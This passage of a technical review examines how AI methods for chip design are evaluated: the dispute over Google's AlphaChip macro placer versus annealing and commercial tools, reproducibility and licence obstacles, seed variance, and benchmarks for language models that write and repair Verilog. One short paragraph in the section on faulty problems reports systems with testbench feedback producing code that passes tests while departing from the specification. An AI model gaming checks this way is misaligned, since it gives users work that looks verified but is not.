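The same experiments are weak evidence against Markov's suspicion that Google's 2021 training and test blocks were too alike. If similarity made the task easier, pre-training on mirrored copies of the target should have helped most, but it did not. On the 12 nm Ariane, the proxy cost (lower is better) was 0.736 after pre-training on the copies, 0.704 from scratch and 0.695 with Google's model. On the 7 nm Ariane, the figures were 0.967, 0.965 and 0.950, in the same order. The evidence is weak because seven copies of one small block are far less training data than Google had.

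Pre-training itself sometimes failed. Cheng and colleagues made seven variants of the 45 nm MemPool Group in the same way and pre-trained on sets of different sizes. Training converged with the sets of three and four variants, but with the set of seven and both sets of five it diverged, meaning that it never settled on consistently good layouts. At 12 nm it diverged with all five sets. They attribute the divergence to diversity in the training sets, which would be a serious weakness in a method that is supposed to learn from many blocks.

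Another possible explanation is that the failed runs had too little data, since they had the least per variant. About 252 processes collected training data in every run, so each variant had 84 of them in the smallest set and 36 in the largest. Google did manage to pre-train on 20 different blocks, so the method can cope with variety under some conditions, and more computing power or longer training might have rescued the failed runs. Cheng and colleagues do not settle that question. The practical result for an outside company is much the same, because the public recipe does not specify how much computing power or training is enough.

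### Larger blocks

In its 2024 addendum, Google wrote that it had used the method in production on blocks with more than 500 macros. Cheng and colleagues tested the method at that size on a version of Ariane four times as large, with 532 macros, and also on one twice as large, with 266.

Training from scratch got worse quickly as the blocks grew. On the double block it produced an estimated wirelength of 2.91 m, 55% more than the 1.88 m from fine-tuning Google's model, though it had only half as many training iterations. On the fourfold block it failed altogether. Cheng and colleagues got training to work there both by starting from Google's model and by starting from one they had pre-trained on six variants of the single and double blocks.

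The researchers' own model improved sharply after about 50 hours, then gained another 4% over the next 125. It finished with a proxy cost of 0.772 and 5.53 m of estimated wire. Google's model started from a worse position but reached lower values on both measures, 0.707 and 3.89 m. Training on pieces of the target was again less useful than training on 20 varied blocks.

Failing to train is an obvious way to scale badly. A subtler one is to keep producing layouts that fall further and further behind what is possible. Nobody knows the best layout of a large block, but four copies of a block can always sit side by side, so the wire should need to grow by no more than about a factor of four. Scaling suboptimality measures the excess. If $W_1$ is the estimated wirelength of the original block and $W_k$ that of the block made of $k$ copies,

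$$\alpha(k) = \frac{W_k}{k \times W_1} - 1$$

A value of 0 means that the placer did as well on the large block as it would have by repeating its own small layout. For the fourfold Ariane:

| Placer | $W_1$ (m) | $W_4$ (m) | $\alpha(4)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, fine-tuned from Google's model | 0.939 | 3.893 | 3.893 / 3.754 − 1 = 0.037 |
| Annealing | 0.804 | 3.424 | 3.424 / 3.217 − 1 = 0.064 |
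| Human experts | 0.931 | 3.827 | 0.028 |
| Cadence | 0.745 | 3.049 | 0.023 |
| RePlAce | 0.952 | 3.727 | −0.022 |

AlphaChip scales better than annealing by this measure, with 3.7% excess wire against 6.4%. But annealing used less wire at both sizes, 14% less on the original block and 12% less on the fourfold block of 532 macros. The gap narrowed only slightly. Annealing also took 10 hours on the fourfold block, against 189 for AlphaChip.

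The measure compares each placer's layout of the fourfold block with four copies of its own single-block layout, so a placer that does poorly on the single block gets an easy target. RePlAce's negative value means that its fourfold layout beat the four copies, so its single-block layout was not very good. The annealer's 6.4% may partly reflect its 12-hour limit, which allowed only 4,000 iterations on the fourfold block, less than a quarter of the number on the single block.

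These blocks are also easy for their size. All 532 macros are identical, and the ideal answer is known to be roughly four repeats of a smaller one. Real blocks of that size mix macros of many shapes. MemPool Group, which has macros in four sizes, is closer to a real block. AlphaChip did best against annealing on that design, and worst at pre-training. Nobody outside Google has published a test of the method on a block with more than 500 macros of mixed sizes.

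### Are 45 nm and 12 nm tests relevant to modern chips?

Goldie and colleagues object to the 2023 study's use of 45 nm and 12 nm designs because factories make newer chips differently. Below 10 nm, factories usually print the finest layers in several passes, a technique called multiple patterning. Goldie and colleagues say this causes routing congestion at a lower density than on older nodes, so they think the reward's weights may need adjusting below 10 nm.

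The objection is reasonable in principle, and Hu and colleagues' results show that a learned model can perform badly when the process node changes. The San Diego group responded by adding 7 nm tests, using Google's Ariane design and ASAP7 versions of the group's three public designs.

AlphaChip's wirelength was no better relative to Cadence's placer or annealing at 7 nm than at 45 nm, which suggests that the old nodes were not the problem. Averaged over the three designs, Cadence's placer used about 20% less wire than AlphaChip at both nodes, and annealing used about 10% less. The one marked change was on Ariane, where human experts used 6% less wire than AlphaChip at 45 nm but 16% more at 7 nm, though they still had better timing. Timing comparisons varied by design, with no consistent trend across nodes.

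Cheng and colleagues go a little too far when they consider the objection fully answered. The files for Google's 7 nm Ariane lack the timing and layout information that a complete flow needs, so the group could measure only proxy cost and wirelength after cell placement. ASAP7 allows the complete flow but is an academic kit. GlobalFoundries' 12 nm was the only real factory process on which the group took layouts through routing. A decisive test would route public designs with a factory's kit at 7 nm or below, but confidentiality makes that hard for academics. Google could run the test, since it has both the kit and the method.

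The objection applies more strongly to most of the learned placers that followed Google's. Cheng and colleagues list eleven papers since 2021 on reinforcement learning for macro placement that report results only on contest designs from old nodes, and none gives power, timing or area after routing. Without results on a recent node or measurements after routing, these papers don't yet support a claim that any of the methods works on a current chip.

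## Rerunning a result: code, data, licences and random variation

Chip-design results are hard to rerun for several reasons. Factories keep their process kits confidential, so most of the San Diego group's 7 nm results come from an academic kit. Companies also protect their designs, software vendors restrict what customers may publish about their tools, and some programs give a different answer each time they run.

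### What a rerun needs

An exact rerun needs seven things. The table lists what usually blocks each one, and how the macro placement dispute stands.

| Needed | Usual obstacle | Google's method | San Diego studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Trade secrets | Learning code public, two functions only as binaries | Public |
| Trained weights | Confidential training data | One model, since August 2024 | Annealing needs none |
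| Netlists | Trade secrets, licence terms | Ariane public, TPU blocks secret | Open designs, but a dispute over the 2023 netlists |
| Process kit | Factory confidentiality | Confidential | Two open kits and one confidential |
| Tool scripts | Vendors' copyright and licences | Some settings secret | Cadence scripts public |
| Software versions | Papers often omit them | Several, with different settings | Stated |
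| Random seeds | Programs that accept none | A seed does not fix the result | Annealing repeats exactly |

Chen and colleagues list data availability as another showstopper for AI in chip layout. Design data is scarce, often not public, and hard to extract from existing design databases.

A rerun with something missing can still be useful, but its scope is narrower. Someone who has Google's code but not its TPU blocks can test the method on other designs but cannot check the numbers in the 2021 paper.

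### What is missing on Google's side

Goldie and colleagues say that Google provides the force-directed placer and the proxy cost calculation as binaries for speed, and that it keeps the old placer available only so that people can reproduce the 2021 method. They also say that the San Diego group did not need to reverse-engineer either function.

That is fair to someone who only wants to run Google's method. It is less helpful to someone building a rival method, because an annealer tries tens of millions of moves per run and must calculate cost quickly inside its own program. The San Diego group therefore wrote its own versions. TILOS's *Our Progress*, the group's dated log, shows when the code to prepare a netlist for the placer appeared. Code for grouping related logic came on 10 June 2022, code for clustering the cells on 12 June, and scripts for the whole preparation on 22 June. The group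 says in the log that Google's documentation of its netlist format was very helpful.

Goldie and colleagues warn that this "massive reimplementation" may have introduced errors. In the late-2025 study, Cheng and colleagues used their own code to guide the annealer's search and Google's binary to compute every final score. An error in the reimplemented cost function would therefore have made the annealer optimise a slightly wrong cost, putting annealing, not AlphaChip, at a disadvantage.

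Outsiders also cannot see what changes between versions of a binary. Google updated its binary from version 0.0.3 to 0.0.4 between the San Diego group's 2023 and 2025 tests. The visible changes over that period included cutting the number of layouts collected per training iteration from 1,024 to 256, raising the penalty for an infeasible placement from 1 to 4, and limiting the size of each training update more tightly.

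The 2021 paper and the public code also use different settings for the proxy cost. The paper gives density and congestion a weight of 0.01 each. According to Cheng and colleagues, the public code used 1.0 for density and 0.5 for congestion, and a Google engineer suggested 0.5 for both in August 2022. The paper averages congestion over the most crowded 10% of the grid, and the code over the most crowded 5%. "Google's method" therefore refers to several different programs, and a rerun means little unless the researchers state which one they used.

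Goldie and colleagues report that TF-Agents, a separate software team at Google, reproduced the paper's results with the original code, then rewrote the method and reproduced them again. This is good evidence that the results did not come from a bug in one team's code, but it doesn't show whether the comparison with human designers was fair. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful reproduction by anyone outside Google.

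The critics' first document, the "Stronger Baselines" draft, was no easier to rerun. It came without code or data, and the San Diego group could not reproduce the draft's figures for Google's method.

### What is missing on San Diego's side

Goldie and colleagues write that they asked the San Diego group for its synthesised 45 nm netlists more than ten times from February 2024 and never received them. The designs' source code, the 45 nm library and the synthesis scripts are public, so anyone with a Cadence licence can synthesise the blocks again, but the new netlists may not match the old ones. Goldie and colleagues point out that the AutoDMP paper's figures for the 45 nm blocks differ from San Diego's, and a difference in netlists is one possible cause.

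In 2022 Google engineers trained the method on the San Diego group's data for the 45 nm Ariane, and the group reports that the training curves and final metrics were similar to its own. Goldie and colleagues reply, correctly, that this confirmed only training from scratch on one simple test. It is still one of the few cases in which two organisations ran the same experiment and compared the results.

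Even the San Diego group cannot exactly regenerate its clustered netlists from 2023, because the standard form of the partitioning program hMETIS accepts no random seed and gives different clusters each time. The group has since written a small program that calls hMETIS through its software library, which accepts a seed. The group also says that all the code, scripts and data behind the journal article are now public.

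Cheng and colleagues published only normalised figures for their 12 nm results because GlobalFoundries' process design kit is confidential. They divided power and wirelength by the values for fine-tuned AlphaChip, cell area by the area of the block, and slack by a target clock period that they did not disclose.

Goldie and colleagues say that this rules out a direct comparison even for someone who has the kit. They are right about timing, because nobody can repeat a timing result without knowing the deadline, but they overstate the problem for wirelength. Another laboratory with the kit could run AlphaChip and annealing on Ariane and check whether annealing again uses about 11% less wire. AlphaChip's own result is a weak reference because it changes from run to run. Dividing by the result of a program that always gives the same answer would have protected the factory's secrets equally well.

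### What tool licences forbid

Published licences support Google's explanation for not naming the two commercial placers in its blind study.

Cadence's *Academic Use Terms and Conditions Addendum for CMC* (2024) covers universities that get their tools through a Canadian research organisation. Cadence forbids them to benchmark its tools or let anyone else do so, and it defines benchmarking as any competitive analysis against rival products. It also forbids using the tools' output to improve a competing tool. Read literally, that would cover training a learned placer on layouts produced by Cadence's tools if the placer competes with Cadence's own. Cadence may also require a university to remove or redact published material if Cadence judges that the material tends to reveal confidential information or breaks the rules on use.

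The same terms bar universities from passing designs or output made with the tools to third parties, with a few exceptions such as sending a layout to a prototyping service. This output includes netlists synthesised with Cadence's software, which may be why the San Diego group did not hand over its netlists, although its contract with Cadence may differ from the Canadian one.

Siemens' *EUROPRACTICE Software Services Academic End User Agreement* (2024) bars European universities from benchmarking the software or disclosing any benchmark result. They need written permission to name a Siemens product in a paper. Siemens promises not to refuse unreasonably if the paper contains no benchmarks or comparisons. It also treats log files and scripts as confidential, so researchers may share them only under a written agreement, and never with a competitor.

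Evidence about Synopsys, the third large vendor, is weaker. Its *"AS IS" Temporary Evaluation License Agreement* (2018) prohibits customers from disclosing comparisons with other products, but Synopsys wrote it for software that analyses computer code, so the terms for its chip-design tools may differ.

These terms probably help explain why so many papers on learned placers compare only with academic tools. Cheng and colleagues did publish results for Cadence's placer, and had Cadence's permission to publish the scripts. They state in a footnote that they "do not perform any benchmarking of the EDA tools", but their tables list the Cadence placer's results next to those of RePlAce and AlphaChip. Whether that counts as benchmarking depends on how Cadence interprets its definition. Anyone planning a similar comparison would be safer asking the vendor first and getting the answer in writing.

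### What has become easier since 2022

At a 2022 meeting on open-source chip software, Junkin, who ran Cadence's academic programme, announced that academic users of the company's tools could now share their scripts for peer review, replication and further research (Junkin, 2022, *Supporting the Scientific Method for the Next Generation of Innovators*). He asked them to acknowledge that the commands and reports remain Cadence's copyright. He also said that the announcement did not override any legal agreement, so the ban on benchmarking stayed in force.

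The San Diego group credits Cadence and Synopsys with changing their policies, and has published scripts for both vendors' tools. The change matters because a flow contains hundreds of choices that a paper has no room to describe. For example, Google's method assumes the power grid takes up 18% of the routing tracks, and the scripts show how the group built a grid to match.

OpenROAD avoids the licence problem because anyone can run it, change it and publish the results. By the early 2020s, its users had taped out more than 180 designs in SkyWater's 130 nm process and one in GlobalFoundries' 12 nm process. It remains unclear whether a ranking of placers under OpenROAD also holds under the commercial tools that companies use.

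Open design kits such as ASAP7 now cover 7 nm, though not for manufacturing. Researchers using ASAP7 can publish every figure without normalising it. Cheng and colleagues converted Google's 7 nm Ariane design from the company's own file format into standard layout formats so that other placement tools can read it.

The kits still lack several things that matter for macro placement:

- No factory manufactures ASAP7 designs, so nobody can check its timing and power models against silicon.
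- Its memories are stand-ins. A generator called FakeRAM produces a block with an outline, pins and timing figures, but no circuit inside. On the 7 nm MemPool Group, a few of these pins lay under a layer that blocks wiring, which caused spacing violations in every placer's layout.
- Few designs exist for these kits. Goldie and colleagues note that fully open designs are typically at 28, 45 or 130 nm.

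The most complete improvement is in rerunning the annealer. Cheng and colleagues provide a container, which packages a program with the exact software environment it needs. They also replaced the calculation of $e^{-\Delta/T}$ with a lookup table, because processors can round the result slightly differently. In annealing, one rounding difference can turn a rejected move into an accepted one, after which the two searches diverge. With the table, each of the 80 workers produced the same layout on every Intel and AMD processor the group tried. Outside researchers, including the chip-design professors Sung-Kyu Lim and Stephan Held, have since replicated annealing results from the study, as has one of the journal's reviewers.

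### The same seed, two outcomes

Google's training code can give different results when rerun under the same conditions. Cheng and colleagues trained it twice on the 12 nm Ariane with the same machine, software, netlist and seed. One run converged, but in the other the loss (the model's training error) never fell. Both ran at about 0.8 training steps per second, so a slow machine does not explain the failure. The group leaves the cause open. One possible cause is the order in which layouts reach the training program. Hundreds of processes send them, and their order of arrival depends on small delays that no seed controls.

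A single run, whether it fails or succeeds, is therefore weak evidence about whether the method can handle a design. This is why Cheng and colleagues repeated the runs that failed, and why a buyer should ask how many attempts a successful result took.

The clustering step, which few papers mention, also adds variation and can double or triple the timing misses of a finished layout. Cheng and colleagues used their seeded version of hMETIS to cluster the 7 nm Ariane five times, which gave between 782 and 791 clusters. They then ran the annealer on each version, keeping the annealer's seed fixed. Four of the layouts had a total negative slack (TNS) between −73 and −99 ns. The fifth had −220 ns, and its slowest path missed the deadline by 398 ps, compared with about 100 ps for the others. Its proxy cost was 0.937, only slightly worse than the others' 0.917 to 0.923.

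Cadence's placer and RePlAce have no seed and return the same layout whenever the input is the same. Their results still depend partly on luck, because changing the clock period by 1 ps, or the block's width by the smallest possible step, gives a different layout. Cheng and colleagues did not measure how different, since they wanted to keep the design fixed, so each figure for these two placers is a single draw from an unknown range. The three releases of Cadence's placer mentioned earlier give some indication of that range, as their TNS on this block differed by as much as 68 ns.

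### A worked significance test

Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on the 7 nm Ariane and ran annealing with ten seeds, then took all 19 layouts through routing. They describe the differences between the methods as statistically significant. The test below uses their published runs but is not from their paper.

Welch's t-test divides the gap between two averages by the uncertainty in that gap:

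$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is a method's average, $s$ its standard deviation (SD) and $n$ its number of runs. For routed wirelength, AlphaChip averaged 1,007,760 µm with an SD of 14,651, and annealing averaged 898,260 µm with an SD of 4,984. The gap is 109,500 µm and its uncertainty is

$$\sqrt{14{,}651^2/9 + 4{,}984^2/10} \approx 5{,}132$$

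so $t$ is about 21.3. The last column of the table gives the $p$-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the two methods were really equally good.

| Final result | AlphaChip, 9 runs (SD) | Annealing, 10 runs (SD) | $t$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routed wirelength (µm) | 1,007,760 (14,651) | 898,260 (4,984) | 21.3 | below 0.000001 |
| Power (mW) | 504.9 (1.3) | 503.7 (1.2) | 2.2 | 0.05 |
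| Worst negative slack (ps) | −136 (30) | −107 (21) | 2.4 | 0.03 |
| TNS (ns) | −160 (88) | −94 (33) | 2.1 | 0.06 |

Every annealing layout used less wire than every AlphaChip layout, so the difference hardly needs a statistical test. AlphaChip's best layout had 985,154 µm of wire and annealing's worst had 904,774 µm.

The $p$-value for the power gap is close to the usual threshold of 0.05, but the gap is only a quarter of one per cent, which is too small to justify choosing one placer over another even if it were statistically significant.

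The evidence for a difference in TNS is borderline. Annealing was better by a large margin on average, 66 ns, but individual AlphaChip runs ranged from −60 to −355 ns, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap, about −3 to 135 ns, just includes zero. A standard rank test, which compares only the order of the results, gives a $p$ of about 0.035, with annealing better in 71 of the 90 possible pairings. These two reasonable tests fall on either side of the 5% significance threshold, so the results support only the claim that annealing probably has better timing on this block.

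These calculations treat the nine AlphaChip runs as independent, but the runs used only three seeds, with three runs each. The seed may matter, since the three runs with seed 333, the default in the group's experiments, had the three worst TNS values. If runs with the same seed tend to give similar results, the nine runs provide less information than nine independent runs would. The most cautious approach is to average the runs for each seed and treat the method as having only three results. With this approach, the wirelength gap is still significant ($p$ below 0.005), but $p$ for TNS rises to about 0.3.

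The ten annealing runs also show the risk of relying on a single run. In the group's main comparison, fine-tuned AlphaChip beat annealing on TNS for this block, with −105.0 ns against −141.1 ns. That annealing run used seed 1, which had the worst TNS of the ten. An average annealing run, at −94 ns, would have beaten AlphaChip's result, which also comes from a single run.

More runs could settle the TNS question. If the true gap and spread match the estimates from these runs, about 18 runs of each method would have an 80% chance of giving a significant result. At the Google Cloud prices that the group quotes, an AlphaChip run on this block costs about $1,200 and an annealing run about $35. Eighteen AlphaChip runs would therefore cost about $22,000, which is a lot for a university group but very little for a company choosing a placer.

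Rerunning a method on Ariane with different random seeds shows only how much its results vary by chance on that design. A claim that the method generalises also needs results from many designs.

### Proposals for shared evaluation

The cheapest remedy is a minimum reporting list. Cheng and colleagues argue that a layout tool should ideally give the same result every time, and that authors should otherwise acknowledge and analyse the variation. For a learned method, a useful list would include:

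- the exact version of the code and of every commercial tool
- every weight and setting in the objective, and any starting positions the method receives
- the number of runs, including failed ones, and whether the headline figure is the best or the average
- the average and SD of the post-route metrics over several seeds, including the seed used for clustering
- which of the seven items in the first table are public, and where

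Such a list would have prevented the part of the macro placement dispute about starting positions. But reviewers can only check that an author has filled in the list. Someone still has to rerun the experiment to find out whether the entries are true.

Contests go further because the organisers do the scoring, which can expose errors that authors' own scores hide. The 2026 macro placement contest run by Partcl and Hudson River Trading specified the software environment and the hardware, and allowed about an hour per design. According to naveenvenkat, some of the winning team's layouts had no overlaps in the team's own 64-bit arithmetic, but overlapped once the official scorer rounded the positions to 32 bits. The team then added small gaps between macros.

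The contest also shows the limits of public test designs. The winning team tested every change on all 17 circuits and kept only those that improved the average score, which ended about a third below its starting value. This was within the rules, but the final score is weak evidence of how the program would do on a new circuit. The team also tailored its search to the parts of the score, which is sensible if the score is the goal, but the score was only a proxy cost. Late in the contest, its program gave congestion five times its official weight when choosing which moves to try, because congestion made up most of the remaining proxy cost.

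Hidden test designs would fix the first of these problems. Entrants would submit a container, and the organisers would run it on circuits that no entrant has seen. This is the most direct test of generalisation available for learned methods, because teams would face new designs whatever they had pre-trained on. Organisers would have to limit submissions, since each score reveals a little about the hidden set. They would also need truly new designs, not variants of Ariane or other open processors that every team has already used for training.

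Scoring finished layouts would fix the second problem, and public benchmarks such as ChiPBench already do so with OpenROAD. A permanent, neutral evaluation server could do the same for anyone who submits a layout. If it used commercial tools, their licences would be an obstacle. Cadence's Canadian terms bar third parties from using the tools and restrict sharing the tools' output. They also exclude some government-funded research, including projects whose results the government may use for production, which could be a problem for a server funded by a public agency. A vendor could grant an exception, and would have less reason to object if its software only measured the layouts and did not compete.

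A server running OpenROAD needs no permission, but the choice of measuring tool affects the results, as the comparison of six tool combinations on one encryption circuit showed for power. The server could use OpenROAD for everyone, and a vendor or chip company could check a sample of the rankings with commercial tools. In principle, a server could hold a factory's 7 nm kit under a confidentiality agreement and publish only ratios to a fixed reference layout. That would answer Google's objection about old nodes better than ASAP7 can, but it would need the factory's consent.

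Both sides of the dispute agree that open designs are needed at modern nodes. Goldie and colleagues ask the community to create more of them below 7 nm. Cheng and colleagues have published three for ASAP7 and invite others to contribute. The NSF workshop recommended public funding for benchmarks, datasets and contests. Its other suggestions include synthetic data and federated learning, in which companies train a shared model without handing over their designs. Federated learning could give models more varied training data, but it would not help outsiders check a result, because the designs would stay secret.

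## Judging language models that write and check hardware code

Researchers can test language models on RTL using hundreds of public problems and scoring programs that anyone can run, which the macro placement dispute lacked. Scores have risen so fast that some of the scepticism of 2025 is out of date. That year He and colleagues titled a paper *Large Language Models for EDA: Future or Mirage?*, and the experts quoted in *Revolution or Hype?* (2025) named invented answers and a shortage of hardware code for training as obstacles. One of them also stressed that a final design needs 100% accuracy across billions of transistors and wires. Models now pass most of the public problems, but passing them is a much lower standard than a final design must meet.

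### How a benchmark scores generated code

Each benchmark problem contains a specification in plain English, and the model answers with Verilog. A testbench then feeds signals to the generated code in a simulator and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Of the two best-known early benchmarks, VerilogEval gets the expected outputs by simulating a reference design, while RTLLM includes them in the testbench.

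The usual score is pass@1, the chance that one attempt passes. *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025) estimates it from five attempts per problem, so a problem solved twice counts as 0.4. Some papers on agents (language models that run tools and revise their own work) use a more generous measure. *ACE-RTL* (2026) counts a problem as solved if any of five trials succeeds. A model with a 0.34 chance of solving each problem on each attempt would score 34% on pass@1 and $1 - 0.66^5$, or about 87%, on this measure. The real gap is smaller because a model fails some problems every time, but the two scores are still not directly comparable.

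An invented example shows how little a pass can mean. The specification reads: "On each clock tick, add the product of a and b to a running total. Clear the total on reset." A model answers:

```verilog
module accumulator(input clk, input reset,
                   input [31:0] a, input [31:0] b,
                   output reg [63:0] total);
  initial total = 0;
  always @(posedge clk)
    if (reset) total <= 0;
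    else       total <= total + a * b;
endmodule
```

A module can pass a testbench that holds reset high for two clock ticks and checks the sums of ten pairs of numbers, but a chip designer may still be unable to use it.

The specification does not state whether reset takes effect immediately or waits for the next clock tick, and this version waits. If the rest of the chip applies reset while the clock is stopped, the total keeps its old value. The testbench won't reveal this because its clock never stops. *RTL-BenchMT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same omission in published problems, where a model has to guess which kind of reset the testbench expects.

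The line `initial total = 0` works only in simulation. A storage element on a manufactured chip powers up with an unpredictable value, and synthesis tools for such chips ignore the line or stop with an error. This module still works because it has a reset, but one without a reset could pass its test and then start up wrongly in silicon. Even some of VerilogEval's reference designs relied on such lines. *EvolVE* (2026) provides a corrected version, produced with experienced engineers, that has explicit reset signals.

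The third problem is timing. An ordinary RTL simulation treats logic as instantaneous, so a circuit can pass the test however slow it is. On the chip, a 32-bit multiplication and a 64-bit addition must both finish within one clock cycle. Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem while building *ChipArc*, an agent system at the research centre imec. Their model wrote a small encryption accelerator that passed all five official tests, but when they laid it out at 45 nm with a 2 ns clock, its slowest path was 13.69 ns late.

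### From single modules to whole projects

Each problem in VerilogEval and RTLLM requires a model to write one small module. The current versions have 156 and 50 problems respectively. In the first tests of VerilogEval's second version, the best model, GPT-4o, solved 63% of the specification-to-RTL problems. *Veri-Sure* (2026) sorts all 156 VerilogEval problems into nine categories and finds too few protocol controllers, buffers and multi-cycle calculations, which make up most real RTL work. Zang and colleagues call the reliance on such module-level tests the "Unit-Test Fallacy".

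NVIDIA released a harder benchmark, Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems (CVDP), in June 2025. About 35 hardware engineers wrote 1,313 problems, and filtering cut them to 783. The problems cover 13 kinds of task, including modifying existing code, fixing bugs and writing tests. A test program that the model never sees scores most of the code. At release, no model solved more than 34% of the code-writing problems, or more than 11% of the single-answer problems that asked for the part of a testbench that checks the outputs.

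CVDP supplies only the files that each problem needs. *HWE-Bench* (Cui, Hou and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the agent a bug report and the project's whole repository, which for the security chip OpenTitan is 1.5 million lines. It contains 417 real bugs from six open-source projects, and a repair counts if a test that failed before the repair passes after it. In April 2026 the best agent, running GPT-5.4, repaired 70.7% of the bugs, and all seven models failed to repair the same 45 bugs. Agents often edited the module where a fault showed up instead of the one that caused it. Others corrected the RTL but did not update the configuration files that had to change with it.

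All of these benchmarks stop before layout. *CLOSER-Bench*, which Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) proposed in July 2026, continues to a finished layout. For one design it sets three tasks: specification to RTL, weak but correct RTL to layout, and specification to layout. An agent that does well on the first two tasks but badly on the third has trouble deciding which stage to go back to when something fails. A layout's score is

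$$R = G \cdot \exp\Big(-\sum_j w_j \max\big(0, \log (m_j / m_j^*)\big)\Big)$$

where $G$ is 1 if the design passes every functional and physical check and 0 otherwise, $m_j$ is a result such as area or delay, $m_j^*$ is its target and $w_j$ its weight. If a valid layout meets every target except area, which is 20% too large and has a weight of 0.5, it scores $1.2^{-0.5}$, or about 0.91. The rules also limit the number of tool runs. On the smallest budget, an agent may run full placement and routing only three times.

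Zhou and colleagues have not yet run the three-way comparison, and their ten-task pilot mixes unrelated tasks. Scores on the other benchmarks have climbed steeply. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026) gives results for VeriRefine, a repair system that uses Claude Sonnet 4.6. Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues ran ChipArc on CVDP with the Chinese model Kimi K3, and Cui, Zhou and Zhuo (2026) reprint the HWE-Bench leaderboard in *OriGent*.

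| Benchmark | Problems | Early best score | Recent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval v2 | 156 | 63%, GPT-4o | All but three problems, VeriRefine |
| RTLLM v2.0 | 50 | 44%, GPT-4o | All but three problems, VeriRefine |
| CVDP | 783 | 34%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89 of 92, 286 of 302 and 73 of 75 in three groups of RTL problems, ChipArc |
| HWE-Bench | 417 | 70.7%, GPT-5.4 | 99.0%, Claude Opus 5.5 |

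The CVDP figures exaggerate the progress because ChipArc's groups leave out the problems on writing tests, which models found hardest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 2025 results average about 43%, not 34%, over the five kinds of task in the group of 302. Kimi K3 solved 60% of that group with its first draft and 95% after repairs. For the repairs, ChipArc runs the official test program on each draft and returns part of the output to the model, which then tries again. The 95% figure therefore shows what the model can do when somebody has already written the tests. A team modifying an existing block may well have them, but a team starting a new block usually does not.

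HWE-Bench avoids this problem because it hides the scoring tests from agents. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both reached 97.1%, so the leading result does not depend on a single model. The newer figures are for version 1.1 of the benchmark, and revised problem statements may explain part of the rise. The original repairs are also public, so some of them may have been in the models' training data.

Cui, Zhou and Zhuo provide better evidence that the skill carries over to new projects. They built 18,257 practice tasks from 90 other hardware projects and trained an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on some of them. Its HWE-Bench score rose from 40.8% to 74.2%. None of the practice tasks came from the six test projects. Tests of learned predictors need the same separation between training and test designs. The original model may have seen those six projects before this training, but that cannot explain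 the gain.

Independent reruns are harder than the public code suggests. The 245 OpenTitan bugs need a commercial simulator from Synopsys, so researchers without a licence can use only the other 172 bugs in the benchmark. Even with the simulator, *Evidence-Guided Repository-Level RTL Repair* (2026) could not run 29 of the OpenTitan tasks and reported results on the remaining 388 tasks across the whole benchmark.

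Minor test settings can also change a ranking. In *GateTruth*, Bhadra (2026) tested seven models on 60 problems with a limit of 4,096 output tokens (word fragments), then again with a limit of 16,384. One model rose from fifth place to first, solving 43 problems instead of 28. The hosted models and scoring software may have changed in the eight days between runs, but the lower limit had clearly cut off some answers before any code appeared.

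### Memorised answers and faulty problems

VerilogEval and RTLLM have been public for years, so models have probably trained on them. In *VeriContaminated*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers per problem from each model and tested for this in two ways. One method measures how alike the answers are, because a model that has memorised an answer tends to produce near copies of it. The other examines the least likely words in a text, since a text the model has not seen usually contains a few words to which it assigns a low probability. Both methods flagged between 97% and 100% of the problems for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

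These contamination rates are probably too high, because a model that has simply learned to write an 8-bit adder will also write nearly the same one 50 times. The two methods also gave different results. For Llama 2 on RTLLM, one flagged 24% of the problems and the other 84%, yet the model solved none of them. Contamination is likely, but the study does not establish how many points it added to any score.

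Rewording the problems is a more direct test. Wang, Liu and colleagues have an agent rewrite each description in another style without changing its meaning, and they call a model overfitted on a problem if it passes the original but fails the reworded one. The test needs several attempts per version, because a model with a 60% chance of passing each version would pass the original and fail the reworded one 24% of the time by luck.

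*Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026) audits VerilogEval, RTLLM and part of a newer benchmark, ChipBench, and finds that 26 of the 236 problems, about 11%, are defective. VerilogEval did best, with 152 sound problems out of 156. Three of VeriRefine's six failures came from specifications that contradict the testbench, including one where the testbench expects a signal that the specification never mentions. VeriRefine is therefore already close to the highest score an honest solution can get.

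Defective problems can also make a system look better than it is. In the same audit, systems that could use the hidden testbench passed more of the defective problems than the researchers' own method did. With enough feedback, a model can produce code that the testbench accepts even where it departs from the specification.

A few mislabelled designs can greatly distort a benchmark's results when models make few errors. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tests whether 12 language models can tell buggy RTL from correct RTL. A later check found that 6 of its 120 "buggy" designs had failed their testbenches only because of simulation quirks. Those six accounted for 59 of the 118 times a model had supposedly missed a bug. Without them, the miss rate falls from about 8% to 4%.

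### Weak tests and the designs they let through

A testbench that catches few errors inflates every model's score. Mutation testing measures this weakness by introducing small faults into a correct design, such as an inverted comparison, and counting how many the testbench catches. Bhadra did this for 46 of RTLLM's 50 designs, and 72% of the testbenches caught fewer than 95% of the faults. Three caught none, and two of those missed an inverted main output. One of the excluded designs has a reference answer that fails its own testbench.

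The 95% threshold is strict, because some changes don't affect a circuit's behaviour and no test can catch them. Only 46 of the 60 testbenches in Bhadra's own collection reach it. But the three scores of zero don't depend on the threshold, and a model's pass on one of those problems means almost nothing.

NVIDIA withholds CVDP's reference solutions to keep models from training on them, which also stopped Bhadra from auditing it. Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues worked around this by starting from designs that had passed. They made faulty versions of 189 such designs and used formal checking to discard changes that did not affect behaviour. Formal checking searches mathematically for any input that makes two designs behave differently, whereas simulation tries only the inputs it is given. CVDP's test programs caught 74% of the remaining faults, compared with 93% for ChipBench's. Six of CVDP's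 test programs would pass any design.

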